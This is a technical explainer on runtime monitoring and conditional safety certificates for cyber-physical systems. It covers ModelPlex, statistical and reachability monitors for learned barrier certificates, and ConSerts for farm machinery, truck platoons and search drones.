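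A slightly worse valve would have made the tank overflow before the second measurement. ModelPlex therefore has a third monitor, which rejects any command that could be unsafe if the real system departs from the model by up to an amount that engineers specify. Engineers can also build the expected errors into the model. In one version of the tank, allowing for a level sensor error of 0.2 litres and a real flow 10% above the command lowers the highest permitted inflow from 0.5 to about 0.36 litres per second. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors give only partial information about their state.

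*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with those in Simplex designs. Both check the controller's decisions, but ModelPlex also checks the model of the physical world and proves its monitors correct. Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for earlier models of adaptive cruise control, speed-limit control, European train control and a robot that avoids collisions. These models all have equations for how the system moves. Engineers have no comparable equations for what a camera should record when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, so the method is harder to apply to learned perception.

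### What sensors can and cannot show

A monitor can check an assumption only if the system can observe it, however engineers derive the monitor. The table sorts some example assumptions by how well monitors can check them.

| Assumption | What the system can observe | What other evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| The approved detector software is running | The version number | The number matches the software |
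| The camera is calibrated | The time since its last calibration | Cameras stay calibrated for six months |
| Another aircraft is where it reports | A second sensor's measurement | The sensor and the report are not wrong in the same way |
| At most one accelerometer is faulty | Nothing reliable | The assumption itself |
| The tank stays close to its model between measurements | Nothing | The assumption itself |

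The car can check the software version directly, but it can check the camera and the aircraft positions only through a proxy *P*, a different condition that is usually true when the assumption *A* is. The monitor checks *P*, and engineers need separate evidence that *P* → *A*. Rushby's theorem then has two assumptions in place of *A*, namely *P* and *P* → *A*, and only *P* is monitored. For example, if *P* is that the camera was calibrated recently and someone knocks the camera the day after its calibration, *P* is still true and the monitor raises no alarm, although *A* is false. A monitor adds less confidence the more often this happens.

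The closer a proxy is to the assumption it stands for, the less evidence is needed to justify using it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also suggest measuring how quickly the camera's images drift, which could reveal that the camera has been knocked when a calendar-based check would not. The proxy for aircraft positions is quite strict. According to Torens and colleagues, the two sources must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in range and 200 feet in altitude, using measurements taken no more than a quarter of a second apart.

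Some assumptions about the accelerometers and the water tank cannot be observed in practice. The tank's monitors use measurements taken at separate moments, and nothing records what the water does in between. Mitsch and Platzer show that some limit on the difference between the system and the model has to be assumed, because no controller can guarantee safety if the difference could be arbitrarily large. Engineers have to justify that limit before operation, using physics and tests.

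If designers cannot justify an unobservable assumption well enough, they can change the design so that safety depends less on it. Rushby suggests that in a case like the 777's, the autopilot could switch to another source of air data. Even if the other unit runs the same software, it probably does not have two faulty accelerometers at the same time. The system still has to detect that the first unit has gone wrong, and a monitor might do this by looking for effects such as sudden changes in data that normally varies smoothly.

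Tyre grip is a borderline case because rain and temperature are only weak proxies for it. A road can be slippery on a dry, mild day if there is oil on it. The example car could avoid relying on these proxies by keeping to the wet-road limit of 17.5 m/s everywhere. The certificate would still have to exclude icy roads, and the car would need a way to recognise them.

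## Monitoring a mathematical certificate in operation

The example car cannot measure tyre grip directly, but it can calculate its barrier function many times a second and check whether the value changes as the proof requires. If the tyres grip less than the proof assumes, the value falls too fast under braking. Worn brakes would have the same effect, so one monitor can cover several assumptions. The check is especially useful when the barrier function is a neural network, because it may be wrong from the start.

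### Why a learned barrier function can be wrong

Like the learned Lyapunov functions described earlier, a learned barrier function can violate its conditions between the states sampled for training, and verifying it everywhere is slow. Many learned barrier functions are neural networks made of linear pieces. According to *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), the slowest step in an earlier verification method is listing every combination of pieces that meets the edge of the safe region. Engineers may therefore deploy a network they have only partly verified. They may also have trained it in a simulator that differs from the real machine.

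A valid barrier function can also become invalid later. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct a valid barrier function for a simulated oscillator, then add a random push from the hundredth time step onwards. They find a state in which the push makes the function violate its condition, so it no longer proves that the oscillator is safe.

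### Checking the conditions on observed states

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) presents two monitors for systems whose equations of motion are unknown. Their inputs are the observed states, the barrier function *B* and a definition of the unsafe states. The simpler monitor warns if the system is in an unsafe state or if *B* breaks one of its conditions, such as the limit on how fast *B* may fall (here d*B*/d*t* ≥ −*B*). It estimates d*B*/d*t* from two successive observations, and the estimate becomes more accurate as the interval between them shrinks.

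Suppose the example car is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road and brakes fully when it is 41.3 m from an obstacle. Its barrier function, the distance that would be left after a stop on a dry road, is 8 m. A tenth of a second later it is 7 m, a fall of about 10 m per second. The condition allows a fall of at most 8 m per second, so the monitor warns, having detected the poor grip without a grip sensor. But the car needs 66.7 m to stop on this road, so the warning comes too late to prevent the collision.

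The other monitor is meant to warn earlier. It estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state, make *B* negative or break the condition on *B*'s rate of change. It searches for the quickest way each could happen, given a limit on acceleration, and warns when an estimated time falls below a threshold the engineers choose. The search is approximate, so the true time could be shorter.

Both monitors also collect training data. Yu and colleagues retrain the controller and the barrier function on the states that caused warnings. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Before retraining, the drone spent 93.99% of its time outside the unsafe states. Retraining on the unsafe states alone raised this to 96.61%, while retraining on all the simpler monitor's warnings raised it to 99.13%. The share of time that *B* met its rate condition rose from 45% to 91%.

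This is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one second of unsafe flight in every two minutes. The function also breaks its condition 9% of the time, so it isn't a proof. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a repaired controller is correct, or even better than the original, although they never saw one get worse. They recommend it for controllers that already have a good safety record, such as 90% or more.

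### Verifying only the states within reach

Full verification covers many states that the system will never visit. If engineers check a barrier function at 100 points along each dimension, a six-dimensional system requires 10¹² checks, but checking a single trajectory takes only about 100. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) use this difference in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* to verify the certificate while the system is running.

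Nobody knows the trajectory in advance, so the monitor has to check a region around it. The inputs are the current state, the barrier function, a model of how the system moves and limits on the control commands. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller. The computation has three steps:

1. Calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time.
2. If the region includes an unsafe state, search between that state and the current one for a point where *B* is zero, which is on the edge of the certified region.
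3. Check the barrier conditions on the linear piece of the network at that point, then on neighbouring pieces within reach.

If any piece fails, the monitor warns, and a fallback controller can take over. Each check is fast because it involves only linear inequalities.

The warning also has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the monitor observes the system every *ε* seconds, and the fallback needs *h* seconds to make the system safe. (Here *h* is a time, not a barrier function.) Each check must finish in less than *ε* seconds, so a check that starts at time *t* may not finish until almost *t* + *ε*. The system then relies on its result until the next check finishes, which may be almost *t* + 2*ε*. If the fallback starts then, it needs another *h* seconds. Each check must therefore cover 2*ε* + *h* seconds of motion.

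For example, the car needs about 3.8 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, including its half-second reaction time. If it observes the road every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must verify about 4 seconds of possible motion in less than 0.1 seconds. When every check meets this deadline and the model is accurate, the barrier conditions are guaranteed to hold along the car's actual path for the next 3.8 seconds if the monitor gives no warning.

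Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another. Six numbers describe its relative position and velocity, and it receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. The table compares full verification beforehand with monitoring during 323 runs from random starting states.

| Barrier network | Full verification | Runs with a violation found, looking 4 s ahead | Looking 20 s ahead |
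|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid, after 6 s | 5 | 181 |

Full verification could not settle whether one network's certificate was valid within two hours, but the monitor found violations in it. A violation means that the certificate fails in some state the satellite could reach. It does not mean that the satellite was about to become unsafe. When the monitor looked only 4 seconds ahead, it found no violations in 318 of the 323 runs with either faulty network, so even a wrong certificate may hold in the states that matter for the next few seconds.

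The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well under the 100 available, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time. Checks take longer near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor has more pieces to verify. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that if the system is close to leaving this region, the fallback may not have time to act.

Because the monitor relies on a model, it handles incomplete verification better than changed dynamics. If a faulty thruster pushes harder than the model allows, the satellite can leave the region the monitor has checked, and the guarantee no longer applies.

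### Testing a certificate against noisy data

The monitors described so far treat the system's motion as predictable. In a system with random disturbances, a single bad step is weak evidence against the certificate, because a gust of wind can push a drone towards danger even if its certificate is correct.

The barrier functions that Cao and colleagues monitor take this into account. Unlike the car's function, theirs have high values for dangerous states. *B* is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average it does not rise from one step to the next (the drift condition). If the drift condition holds everywhere, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of *B*. For example, a run that starts with *B* at 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of becoming unsafe.

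The monitor treats the drift condition as a hypothesis and collects evidence against it. Its only input during operation is the value of *B* at each step, which it uses to update a running score that starts at 1:

1. Choose a number *λ* between 0 and 1/*B*, using only what has happened so far.
2. Observe the next state and calculate *δ*, the change in *B*.
3. Multiply the score by 1 + *λδ*.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

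The limit on *λ* prevents the score from becoming negative. If the drift condition holds, *δ* is zero or negative on average, so the score does not grow on average, however the monitor chooses *λ*. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of the score ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. For *α* = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20.

The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games. However the gambler bets, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The monitor can therefore check the score after every step and still keep the chance of a false alarm within the 5% limit. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every step would make a false alarm increasingly likely.

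The simplest rule, called Direct, always sets *λ* to 1/*B*. Here are three steps with invented values:

| Step | *B* | *δ* | *λ* | Factor 1 + *λδ* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.020 | | | | 1 |
| 1 | 0.030 | +0.010 | 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.024 | −0.006 | 33.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.060 | +0.036 | 41.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

With this rule, the score is always the current value of *B* divided by its starting value. In this run, *B* would have to reach 0.4 to trigger an alarm. If *B* had started at 0.1, it would have to reach 2, so a function that never exceeds 1 could not trigger an alarm.

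Cao and colleagues also propose an adaptive rule, which uses a larger *λ* when *B* has recently been rising steadily and sets *λ* to zero when *B* has mostly been falling. Suppose *B* falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and then climbs to 0.8. The Direct rule ends with a score of 2. A rule that set *λ* to zero during the fall and to 1/*B* during the climb would end with a score of 8. The adaptive rule takes a few steps to respond, so it would end with somewhat less than 8.

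### How often the alarm is right

Cao and colleagues tested both rules with *α* = 5%. For each system, they chose 1,000 starting states and simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each state. The table shows one system with a valid certificate and another whose learned certificate they had proved invalid.

| Result | Direct rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate: highest alarm rate from any starting state | 4.8% | 0.9% |
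| Invalid certificate: highest alarm rate from any starting state | 69.4% | 96.3% |
| Invalid certificate: starting states with an alarm rate above 5% | 24% | 79% |

Both rules kept false alarms below 5%, as the theorem guarantees. The highest alarm rates for the invalid certificate come from the most favourable starting state, so they overstate how well detection usually works. In a version of the test that required stronger evidence early in each run, the adaptive rule raised an alarm in only 47% of all runs with the invalid certificate.

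An alarm means that the data no longer support the certificate, but it does not necessarily mean that an accident will follow. After Cao and colleagues added the random push to the oscillator, 47% of runs raised an alarm, but the oscillator never left its safe region. In the system with the invalid learned certificate, however, 43% of runs became unsafe without intervention. Stopping the system at each alarm reduced this to 23%, so about half of the unsafe runs had no alarm in time.

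The 5% limit also applies to each run separately, because the score restarts at 1. A robot that makes 100 runs a day with a valid certificate could average up to five false alarms a day. To limit the chance of any false alarm in a day to 5%, engineers could raise the threshold in each run from 20 to 2,000, but genuine alarms would then take longer.

### Stopping a robot arm

Cao and colleagues also tried the monitor on a simulated robot arm. Its controller, *π*₀.₅, is a pre-trained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm's three tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers trained a barrier function for each task on 20 normal runs, then introduced faults such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints.

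With this stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 19 of 180 faulty runs, compared with 83 without it. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults. Calculating *B* and updating the score took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step, less than 1% of the 50 milliseconds between commands.

To get earlier alarms, the researchers allowed a higher risk of false ones. They set *α* to 10% and used a threshold that rose from about 3.7 to 10 during each run. The lower starting threshold raises the limit on the probability of a false alarm to about 27% per run. With a constant threshold of 10, the arm would have left its workspace in 40 faulty runs instead of 19.

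Many of the missed cases happened too fast for the monitor. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before the score could reach the threshold. Stopping the arm also did not help it finish the task, which it completed in 12 of the faulty runs without the stop and in 10 with it. The researchers then used data from separate monitored runs to correct the commands, much as Yu and colleagues retrain their controllers. After the correction, the arm completed the task in 101 of the 180 runs and left the workspace in one.

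### Small violations take longer to detect

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to a wider range of certificates, including ones for reaching a goal. In one example, a robot either moves a small step towards its target or slips back by the same distance, and the certificate assumes that it slips a quarter of the time. The test multiplies the score by 1 + 0.75*λ* after a slip and by 1 − 0.25*λ* after a forward step, so the score does not grow on average if the assumption is correct.

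With *λ* = 0.5, these factors are 1.375 and 0.875. If a slope makes the robot slip half the time, one slip and one forward step together multiply the score by about 1.2, so the score typically reaches 20 in about 32 steps. If the robot slips 30% of the time, the score typically takes about 1,450 steps to reach 20. Even with the best fixed value of *λ*, it would take about 470.

The experiments show the same difficulty. In one test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller by 5%, which broke the certificate's condition at every step. None of the three versions of their monitor detected this in more than 19 of 50 runs. When the controller was weakened by 20%, all three detected it in every run. Giacobbe and colleagues also prove that if a violation is strong and persistent enough, the monitor will probably detect it within a certain number of steps, which roughly quadruples when the violation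 is half as strong.

Violations confined to one region are also hard to detect, because evidence from other regions can hide them. One version of the monitor therefore gives more weight to past observations from similar states. In a simulated building that had lost 8% of its heating, this version raised an alarm in all 50 runs, though it needed a median of 3,043 observations to do so. The other two versions raised no alarms.

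An alarm does not identify the cause either. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run several tests of this kind at once to diagnose why a robot's data have changed. They test for changes in the data, not for violations of a certificate.

### Evidence in favour of a certificate

These tests collect evidence against a certificate, so the absence of an alarm may only mean that the evidence is still weak. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, reverse the test. Their controller uses a barrier function with an extra margin for errors in its model. The method starts with a large margin that engineers already know to be safe and tests whether a smaller one would be enough.

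The hypothesis is now that the error exceeds the smaller margin at least, say, 10% of the time. In one example, each step within that margin multiplies the score by 1.05, and each step outside it multiplies the score by 0.55. After 62 steps in a row within the margin, the score passes 20 and the monitor certifies the smaller margin. One step outside cancels about 12 steps within. In a simulated maze, one version of the method reduced a robot's average travel time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds.

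The certificate concerns the past, and the risk may have risen since. Trakas and colleagues therefore limit how far conditions may change before the controller stops relying on the certificate, and they keep starting new tests. Engineers must supply a model of the system, the initial safe margin and a limit on how quickly the risk can grow.

### What the monitors need to know

The three main methods differ in how much they need to know about the system and in what they guarantee.

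| Method | Information needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Observed states, the barrier function and the unsafe states; a system or simulator that can be run to collect training data | None for the repaired controller or certificate |
| Henzinger and colleagues | The current state, the barrier function and unsafe states, a model of the motion and limits on commands | If there is no warning, the certificate's conditions hold along the system's path for the next *h* seconds |
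| Cao and colleagues | The value of the barrier function at each step | If the certificate is valid, the chance of a false alarm in a run is at most *α* |

As long as the model is right, the absence of a warning from Henzinger and colleagues' monitor is strong evidence that the system will be safe in the near future. An alarm from Cao and colleagues' monitor is good evidence that the certificate is wrong, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that it is right. Engineers could run both monitors on the same system, since a change in dynamics that invalidates the model might still show up in the values of *B*.

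None of the three papers tests a certificate composed from modules. Yu and colleagues treat other drones and ships as obstacles and leave systems with several controllers to future work. Henzinger and colleagues monitor one satellite with one certificate, and Cao and colleagues use a single certificate for each system or task. Methods for composing certificates exist, including those of Alavi and colleagues and the small-gain method in *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025), but they build the combined certificate at design time.

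In principle, the test that Cao and colleagues use could monitor the combined function for a platoon of trucks, because it requires only the function's value. An alarm would not show which truck had changed, so engineers might have to reassess all of them. A separate monitor for each truck could help identify the one that changed, but each truck's condition also depends on its neighbours' values, so the trucks would have to share those values reliably. Adding monitors also increases the chance of a false alarm. To keep that chance at 5% across ten trucks, engineers could raise each monitor's threshold from 20 to 200, but a fault in any one truck would then take longer to detect.

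## Certificates that systems check when they connect

In the earlier examples, engineers composed the certificates before operation, when they knew which modules would run together. A farmer who couples one company's tractor to another company's baler may create a combination that no engineer has examined. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, let software on the machines calculate whether the machines can cooperate safely. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed ConSerts at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering.

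### Too many combinations and no integrator

A round baler is a towed machine that picks up cut hay or straw from a row, called a swath, and rolls it into bales. With Tractor Implement Management (TIM), the baler can also control the tractor. It steers the tractor along the swath, stops it when the bale is big enough, and ejects the bale. A scanner on the front of the tractor, perhaps from a third company, can measure the swath so the baler can choose a better speed and path.

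The baler's manufacturer knows from an industry standard how to send the tractor a command, but not how safely the tractor will carry it out. When *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) described this example, TIM products worked only in pairs that their manufacturers had analysed together. Analysing products together soon becomes impractical, because just 120 products (fifty tractors, fifty balers and twenty scanners) make 50,000 combinations.

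Responsibility is also unclear. A car manufacturer assembles its suppliers' parts and is responsible for the finished car, but here the farmer does the assembling. The example assumes the manufacturers have agreed that the maker of the controlling application, in this case the baling software, is responsible for the whole combination while it operates. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) extends this rule to other temporary groups, such as platoons. One system organises the cooperation and is responsible for its safety until the group breaks up.

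### What a ConSert contains

A ConSert has four parts:

- Guarantees, ranked from best to worst.
- Demands, which are assumptions about other systems that those systems' own guarantees may satisfy.
- Run-time evidence, which consists of facts established during operation, such as a sensor passing its self-test.
- A Boolean function for each guarantee, which combines demands and evidence using "and" and "or" to calculate whether the guarantee holds.

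People do the difficult reasoning at design time. The baler's manufacturer analyses the hazards of the whole combination, including those that begin in the tractor. It uses ordinary safety engineering for causes inside the baler and addresses causes outside it through demands or run-time evidence. Safety experts, an independent organisation or an authority then check the argument that each guarantee follows from its conditions.

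After that, the machines only have to calculate which conditions are true, without ever constructing a new safety argument. This extends Rushby's run-time certification, which concerned the assumptions of a single system, to systems that connect for the first time during operation.

### The baler's three guarantees

One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself while somebody is standing next to it. This could kill the bystander, who could do nothing about it. The farm machinery standard ISO 25119 uses performance levels to set how rigorously engineers must guard against a hazard. It requires level d for this one if people are exposed to it for 1–10% of the operating time, as they might be near houses, and the less strict level c if they are exposed for only 0.1–1%.

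The baler therefore has three guarantees:

| Rank | What the baler may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fully automatic baling anywhere |
| 2 | Fully automatic baling away from houses |
| 3 | No automatic steering and no automatic start from standstill |

The 2015 paper writes part of the top guarantee as `SelfAcc{,Standstill}.AgPL = d`, which means that protection against self-acceleration at a standstill meets level d. The conditions for each guarantee might be as follows (they are invented for illustration):

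- *T*d: the tractor guarantees, to level d, that it will not start by itself.
- *T*c: the tractor guarantees the same to level c.
- *S*: the scanner guarantees accurate measurements of the swath.
- *I*: the tractor and the scanner get their positions from separate satellite receivers.
- *A*: the machines are away from houses, according to their position and a map.

The first three are demands, and the other two are run-time evidence. The Boolean functions are

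*G*₁ = *T*d ∧ *S* ∧ *I*

*G*₂ = *T*c ∧ *S* ∧ *I* ∧ *A*

*G*₃ = true,

where ∧ means "and". The lowest guarantee has no conditions, so the baler can always fall back on it.

The calculation starts with the tractor and the scanner, which are called leaf systems because they have no demands of their own. Suppose the tractor has a wheel sensor and a radar that can each detect unwanted movement. Its ConSert might offer level d if both work and level c if at least one does. The scanner offers its guarantee if it passes a self-test. The baler, at the root of the hierarchy, receives these results, adds its own evidence and selects the highest-ranked guarantee that holds.

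| Situation | *T*d | *T*c | *S* | *I* | *A* | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works, near a village | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| The radar fails in a remote field | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| The radar fails near a village | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| The scanner fails in a remote field | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| The scanner shares the tractor's receiver | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |

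Guarantee 2 still allows automatic baling in the remote field despite the failed radar. A certificate without alternatives would have to require level d everywhere, so the same failure would stop automatic baling. If the scanner fails, the farmer could switch to the baler's standard configuration, which does not use a scanner and would have its own ConSert.

### Two sound guarantees that share a part

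The condition about separate receivers shows why guarantees from individual machines are not enough. Suppose the baler compares the tractor's position with the scanner's to detect when the tractor drifts off the swath. If each position is wrong once in a thousand hours, and the errors are independent, both are wrong in the same hour only about once in a million hours. But if both positions come from one receiver with the same error rate, they go wrong together once in a thousand hours, and the baler can't detect the error by comparing them.

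The tractor and the scanner may both be as accurate as guaranteed. The dependence arises only when somebody plugs the scanner into the tractor's receiver, so someone has to check the combination. One method is to trace each service down through the hierarchy, list every component it uses, and look for components on both lists.

This evidence requires the machines to exchange information, so manufacturers must agree on its format. A company has more freedom to choose the format of evidence that stays inside one machine. The method also misses any component that nobody has listed. Two receivers that have the same software defect, or that share a power cable neither list mentions, would still look independent.

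### Matching numbers

Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction to ConSerts for engineers, describes two separate checks. When systems connect, software checks whether their certificates are compatible in principle, meaning that each demand is matched by a guarantee for the same type of service with values at least as good as the demand requires. During operation, monitors repeatedly calculate which guarantees currently hold.

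The main example is a robot that picks parts out of boxes while a person works nearby. The robot needs enough time to stop before the person can reach it. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the robot, and the calculation assumes that people approach at 1.6 m/s. Part of the monitored zone's depth allows for the scanner's response time and measurement errors, and for a person's reach. Dividing the remaining depth by 1.6 m/s gives the time the scanner can guarantee.

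Suppose the zone is 3 m deep and these allowances use up 1.4 m. The remaining 1.6 m gives one second. The certificate for the workspace subtracts 0.1 seconds for communication, leaving the robot 0.9 seconds. If the robot needs 1.2 seconds at full speed and 0.6 at reduced speed, it is allowed to run only at reduced speed. Making the zone half a metre deeper would give it just over 1.2 seconds, enough for full speed.

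Some run-time evidence comes from people. One guarantee in the example holds if

(the far zone is empty *or* the detected object approaches at no more than 2 m/s) *and* a safety engineer has approved the installation.

The monitors treat a missing value as false, so a disconnected sensor can only remove guarantees. They also take a majority vote over recent readings so that one bad reading does not stop the robot. With three readings per vote and ten readings a second, the vote can delay detection of a real failure by up to 0.2 seconds, during which a person walks another 32 cm. Engineers have to include this distance in the stopping calculation.

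According to Fraunhofer IESE, the generated monitoring software has about 150 lines of fixed code and about ten more for each ConSert element, so engineers can review it by hand.

### A platoon that loses a sensor

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, develop ConSerts for two trucks. A person drives the leading truck, and software controls the speed of the follower. Driving close together saves fuel by reducing air resistance, but the follower must still be able to stop if the leader brakes hard. The smallest safe gap is

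*v*F*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*F + *aρ*)²/(2*b*F) − *v*L²/(2*b*L).

Here *v*F and *v*L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and *ρ* is the follower's reaction time. The formula describes the worst case, in which the follower accelerates at its maximum rate *a* until it reacts and then brakes at only *b*F, while the leader brakes at its maximum rate *b*L. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's.

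The follower gets the leader's speed by radio. If the leader is slower than it reports, it will stop in a shorter distance than the follower expects, so the gap will be too small. At a reported 80 km/h, with the leader braking at up to 9.81 m/s², an error of 2 km/h requires about 1.2 m of extra gap, and an error of 4 km/h requires about 2.5 m.

| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Speed error of at most 2 km/h | The wheel sensors and a separate estimate from engine speed both work |
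| Leader | Speed error of at most 4 km/h | The estimate from engine speed works |
| Follower | Safe platooning with a small gap | Leader's error at most 2 km/h; radio delay under 300 ms; own speed measurement works |
| Follower | Safe platooning with a larger gap | Leader's error at most 4 km/h; the same radio and speed conditions |
| Follower | No platooning | None |

If the leader's wheel sensors fail, the leader can guarantee only the larger error. The follower then loses its top guarantee but keeps the next one, and the platoon continues with a larger gap. If the radio delay exceeds 300 ms, both platooning guarantees fail and the trucks must separate.

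Reich and colleagues make the follower responsible for the whole platoon, because only the follower can bring it to a safe state when the radio link is down. They also recommend designing the cooperation to minimize the demands the trucks make on each other, since manufacturers have to agree on the definition of every demand. They derive the certificates from a hazard analysis but do not test them on the road.

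### Carrying more of the safety case

A ConSert leaves out the argument and test results that justify its conditions. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues propose keeping these in a Digital Dependability Identity (DDI), a machine-readable record of a component's safety requirements, the arguments that it meets them and the supporting analyses. The manufacturer issues the DDI with the component and maintains it throughout the component's life.

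DDIs are also meant to be useful before systems connect. Suppliers use different analysis tools, and a common format would let a manufacturer combine their results while still letting suppliers hide confidential details. The 2015 paper notes that a car company may have to assure more than a thousand variants of a powertrain control system in a year. It calls ConSerts an "embryonic" form of DDI. In the platoon study, the design-time DDI holds the full safety case, and the trucks carry only the guarantees, demands and evidence they need on the road.

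Dynamic safety contracts tie the certificate more closely to how a vehicle drives. Müller's *Contract-Based Safety Certification for the Dynamic Adaptation Behavior of Networked Embedded Systems* (2019) links each combination of satisfied guarantees to a range of safe behaviour. A contract may produce a yes-or-no result, such as whether a vehicle may join a platoon, or a quantity, such as the driving distance. If the vehicles can no longer cooperate safely, they use the guarantees that still hold to choose the best reduced mode. Müller applied the contracts to a simulated platoon and to automated parking.

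Mirzaei and colleagues go further and reassemble the safety case. Their systems consist of services, such as a distance sensor or an obstacle detector, that can be connected in new ways during operation. Engineers write one argument module in advance for each service and each safety property. A basic service has a complete argument. The argument for a combined service has open references, which software links to the arguments for the services it is considering. The software then checks that every module's assumptions match another module's guarantees, and rejects any configuration that fails.

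In their example, two factory robots build a map of obstacles using a distance sensor, an obstacle detector and a map generator. Each robot has all three services and can borrow the other's. The map's failure rate is the sum of the three services' failure rates. If one robot's sensor breaks, the software can recalculate the sum with the other robot's sensor and check whether it is still low enough. The sum would leave out failures of the radio link between the robots unless the link was also counted as a service.

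Mirzaei and colleagues count 20 configurations, the number of ways to choose any three of the six services. If a map needs one service of each kind, there are only eight. Engineers could easily assess either number by hand, but realistic systems may have thousands. The paper provides a tool for writing the modules but leaves for future work an automatic analysis of whether their contracts are compatible.

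### Trials and industrial use

Most of the evidence so far shows that engineers can build such certificates, but not that the certificates prevent accidents. Schneider's thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), found the approach feasible but identified limitations. Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos later wrote software that automatically generates monitors from ConSerts, and demonstrated it on a manufacturing task with a robot.

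The most ambitious trial involves drones that search for people after a disaster. Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, tested a group of them in the field and in simulation. Each drone's ConSert combines results from monitors of its battery, rotors, communications, camera and navigation, and from a detector of cyber-attacks. Navigation has several levels:

- The best level guarantees an error of less than 0.5 m.
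- With help from nearby drones, a drone can guarantee less than 0.75 m.
- Other methods, including navigation by camera, guarantee less than 1 m.
- If none of these is available, the drone makes an emergency landing.

Each drone uses its navigation and reliability levels to determine whether it can take on extra work, continue its own task, hold its position, return to base or land at once. A ConSert for the whole mission then determines whether the group can finish as planned, needs to redistribute the work or must leave some of it undone. The ranked guarantees therefore help organise the search as well as keep it safe.

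Nikolaou and colleagues report that the drones were available 91% of the time and that the search algorithm was 99.8% accurate. When an attacker sent false satellite signals to a drone, the system detected the attack, and other drones guided the affected one to a safe landing. Neither percentage measures accidents, and because all these results are for the complete system, with its many monitors, they do not show how much the ConSerts contributed.

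Farm machinery uses a simpler check. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an industry association, issues a digital certificate to each TIM product that passes its tests. AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* describes how the tractor and the implement check each other's certificates when they first connect, then exchange a shared key that they check again at later starts. Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* (2020) reported the first certified tractors and implements, including a tractor series and round balers from Kubota. Test laboratories such as DLG in Germany also offer the tests, and DLG's *AEF ISOBUS Conformance Tests* lists TIM among the functions tested.

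This solves much of the pairing problem, because each company certifies its own product once. But the check AEF describes establishes only that both machines passed. A ConSert could also calculate that a particular tractor with a failed radar is still good enough for a remote field. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* offers companies methods and software to do this. It also suggests using the certificates during development to manage products with many variants or certify a system in steps.

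### Shared definitions and uncertain facts

Farm machines form a closed group. A particular tractor and baler may never have been connected before, but their manufacturers follow the same standards and know in general how a tractor and an implement work together. Systems in an open group have no such common rules. For example, a driverless car and a combine harvester that meet on a narrow lane might have no common definition of "clear path", even if both have excellent certificates.

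Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organisations to define the terms for each industry. Even then, software can compare only names, units and values, so two certificates can match even if their makers mean different things by "standstill". The aircraft signal for "flaps extended" has the same weakness.

Boolean conditions also hide uncertainty. Suppose a guarantee depends on ten pieces of evidence, and each is correct 99% of the time. If their errors are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is wrong, but the function just returns "true". Engineers can set stricter thresholds for each piece of evidence, but the machines will lose guarantees more often when nothing is wrong. In 2024, Schneider and colleagues suggested that future certificates could calculate with probabilities instead.

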